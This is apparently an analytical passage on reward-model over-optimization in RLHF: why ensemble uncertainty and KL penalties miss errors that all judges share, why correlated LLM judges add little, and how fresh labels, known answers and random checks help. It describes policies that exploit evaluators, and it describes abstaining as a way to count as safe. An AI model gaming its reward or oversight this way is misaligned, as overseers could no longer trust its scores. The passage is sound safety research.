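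An error shared by all the reward models can matter even if it is very rare before training, because optimization selects for high scores. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers contains an error that every reward model scores above all correct answers. A test on 100 random answers would miss it 99% of the time. Best-of-10,000 sampling would find it 63% of the time, at a KL divergence from the reference model of at most 8.2 nats. The uncertainty penalty lowers the scores of errors that the reward models disagree about, so the errors that still rank highest tend to be ones they agree on.

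Both penalties can fail together when the reference policy is safe only in familiar situations. For example, a delivery robot's trusted controller might brake two meters before an obstacle, which is enough on a dry floor but too late on ice, so returning control to it wouldn't prevent a crash. The KL divergence compares action probabilities within a given situation, so copying the controller on ice incurs no penalty. An ensemble trained on dry floors may also agree that two meters is enough, much as the networks in Khan and Šiljak's test disagreed less when the floor became slippery.

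Over a long task, small deviations can add up without any single step looking unusual. Suppose a policy departs from its reference by 0.01 nats per step, and each departure earns 0.01 points more than it should after the uncertainty penalty. After 1,000 steps, the policy has departed by 10 nats, the smaller of the two budgets in the silent-teacher experiment, and earned 10 points too many. The excess grows this large because a shared bias gives every error the same sign. Independent errors of the same size that averaged zero would typically add up to only about 0.3 points.

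### When both penalties are too strong

The two penalties can also fail together by preventing the policy from improving. This is likely when the rare actions are also the uncertain ones, because both penalties then respond to the same lack of data. In the original example, if the error bars reflect how often the reference policy takes each action, they are 0.05 for A and 0.21 for B and C. With $\kappa=3$ and $\beta=1$, the policy takes B, the best action, 4.2% of the time, which is less often than the reference policy does. It earns 0.493, slightly less than the 0.495 from plain imitation.

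The other extreme is a policy that does nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that an algorithm that always abstains counts as safe by definition. In consensus sampling, lowering $s$, the number of models assumed to be safe, makes answers safer and abstentions more frequent, and with $s=0$ the algorithm never answers. The SafeLife player that stopped moving at high penalty weights would likewise have scored very well on side effects. A test that measures only harm can't detect this failure, so tests also need to measure how much useful work the policy does compared with imitation.

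Adding a second penalty can block many more useful changes to a policy but few or no additional harmful ones. Suppose each penalty blocks 90% of harmful changes and 30% of useful ones. If the two err independently, 1% of harmful changes and 49% of useful ones get past both. If they miss the same harmful changes, 10% of harmful changes get past both, and the figure for useful ones may still be only 49%.

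### Four possible repairs

The usual proposals are more varied ensembles, fresh labels, an independent reference policy and asking for help. The first three change different parts of the altered example. The table gives the average true reward after each change, assuming that it works perfectly and that $\kappa=1$ and $\beta=0.2$:

| Change | Uncertainty penalty | KL penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
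| None | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| More varied ensemble: the error bar for C returns to 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Fresh labels: the estimate for C falls to 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Independent reference: 90% A, 5% B, 5% C | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

**More varied ensembles.** Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining share fewer errors, and the results of Christian and colleagues suggest that mixing Llama, Gemma and Qwen would expose some biases of each. But adding models has sharply diminishing returns. If the errors of $J$ equally accurate judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as

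$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Even infinitely many judges with that correlation would be worth only 4.8. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different providers.

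In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Adding a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a different kind of grading system.

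Those studies used fixed answers, and selection makes the task harder. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, but choosing by the judges' mean score found a correct one for only 10%. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using all five judges beat using one by about 3 percentage points on average.

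In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested fresh labels as a remedy, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the gold model labeled answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Over-optimization shrank each round, though a little remained after the fourth. Most variants improved little after the third. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the newest.

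Policies that continued from an earlier round often didn't recover from early over-optimization. Restarting from the original policy each round was more robust but limited how much the policy could improve. So resetting the reference policy, which helped on some tasks in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, carries a risk if the policy has already learned to exploit the reward model.

The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment shows that fresh labels can fix errors due to thin data. Raters who like long or flattering answers will presumably like them in every round, so their fresh labels would repeat the same bias. Replacing the raters with a language model has a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such a judge marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answer, which happens especially often when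 the judge and the model it is judging come from the same provider.

Labels based on known answers avoid this. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run with a single evaluator but gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when it had answers to 10% of the problems and fell only slightly when it had 1%, possibly because the exploit was the same on every problem and failed wherever the evaluator could compare answers. If each problem had a different exploit, this method would probably require many more known answers. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

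The support for using an **independent reference policy** is mostly indirect. It comes from the arithmetic in the table and from evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, but none of these experiments changed only the source of the reference policy. The new source also has to be trustworthy. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends consensus sampling by excluding models identified as unsafe for a task. It describes groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones, but a flaw in widely used training data could make unsafe models the majority.

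A policy that asks for help only when it is uncertain would never ask about C, because C's error bar is as small as the others'. The guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agent and for the robot of Wendl and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen.

Random checks don't depend on the error bars, and they work best on the trained policy's behavior, because optimization makes a rare error common. In the altered example, the anchored policy takes C 88% of the time, so the first check will probably reveal the problem. If training raises the one-in-10,000 error to 10% of answers, 100 random checks will almost certainly include it. The checker still has to recognize the error, which is doubtful if the checker shares the original raters' preferences, and a check after the fact comes too late if the harm is irreversible.
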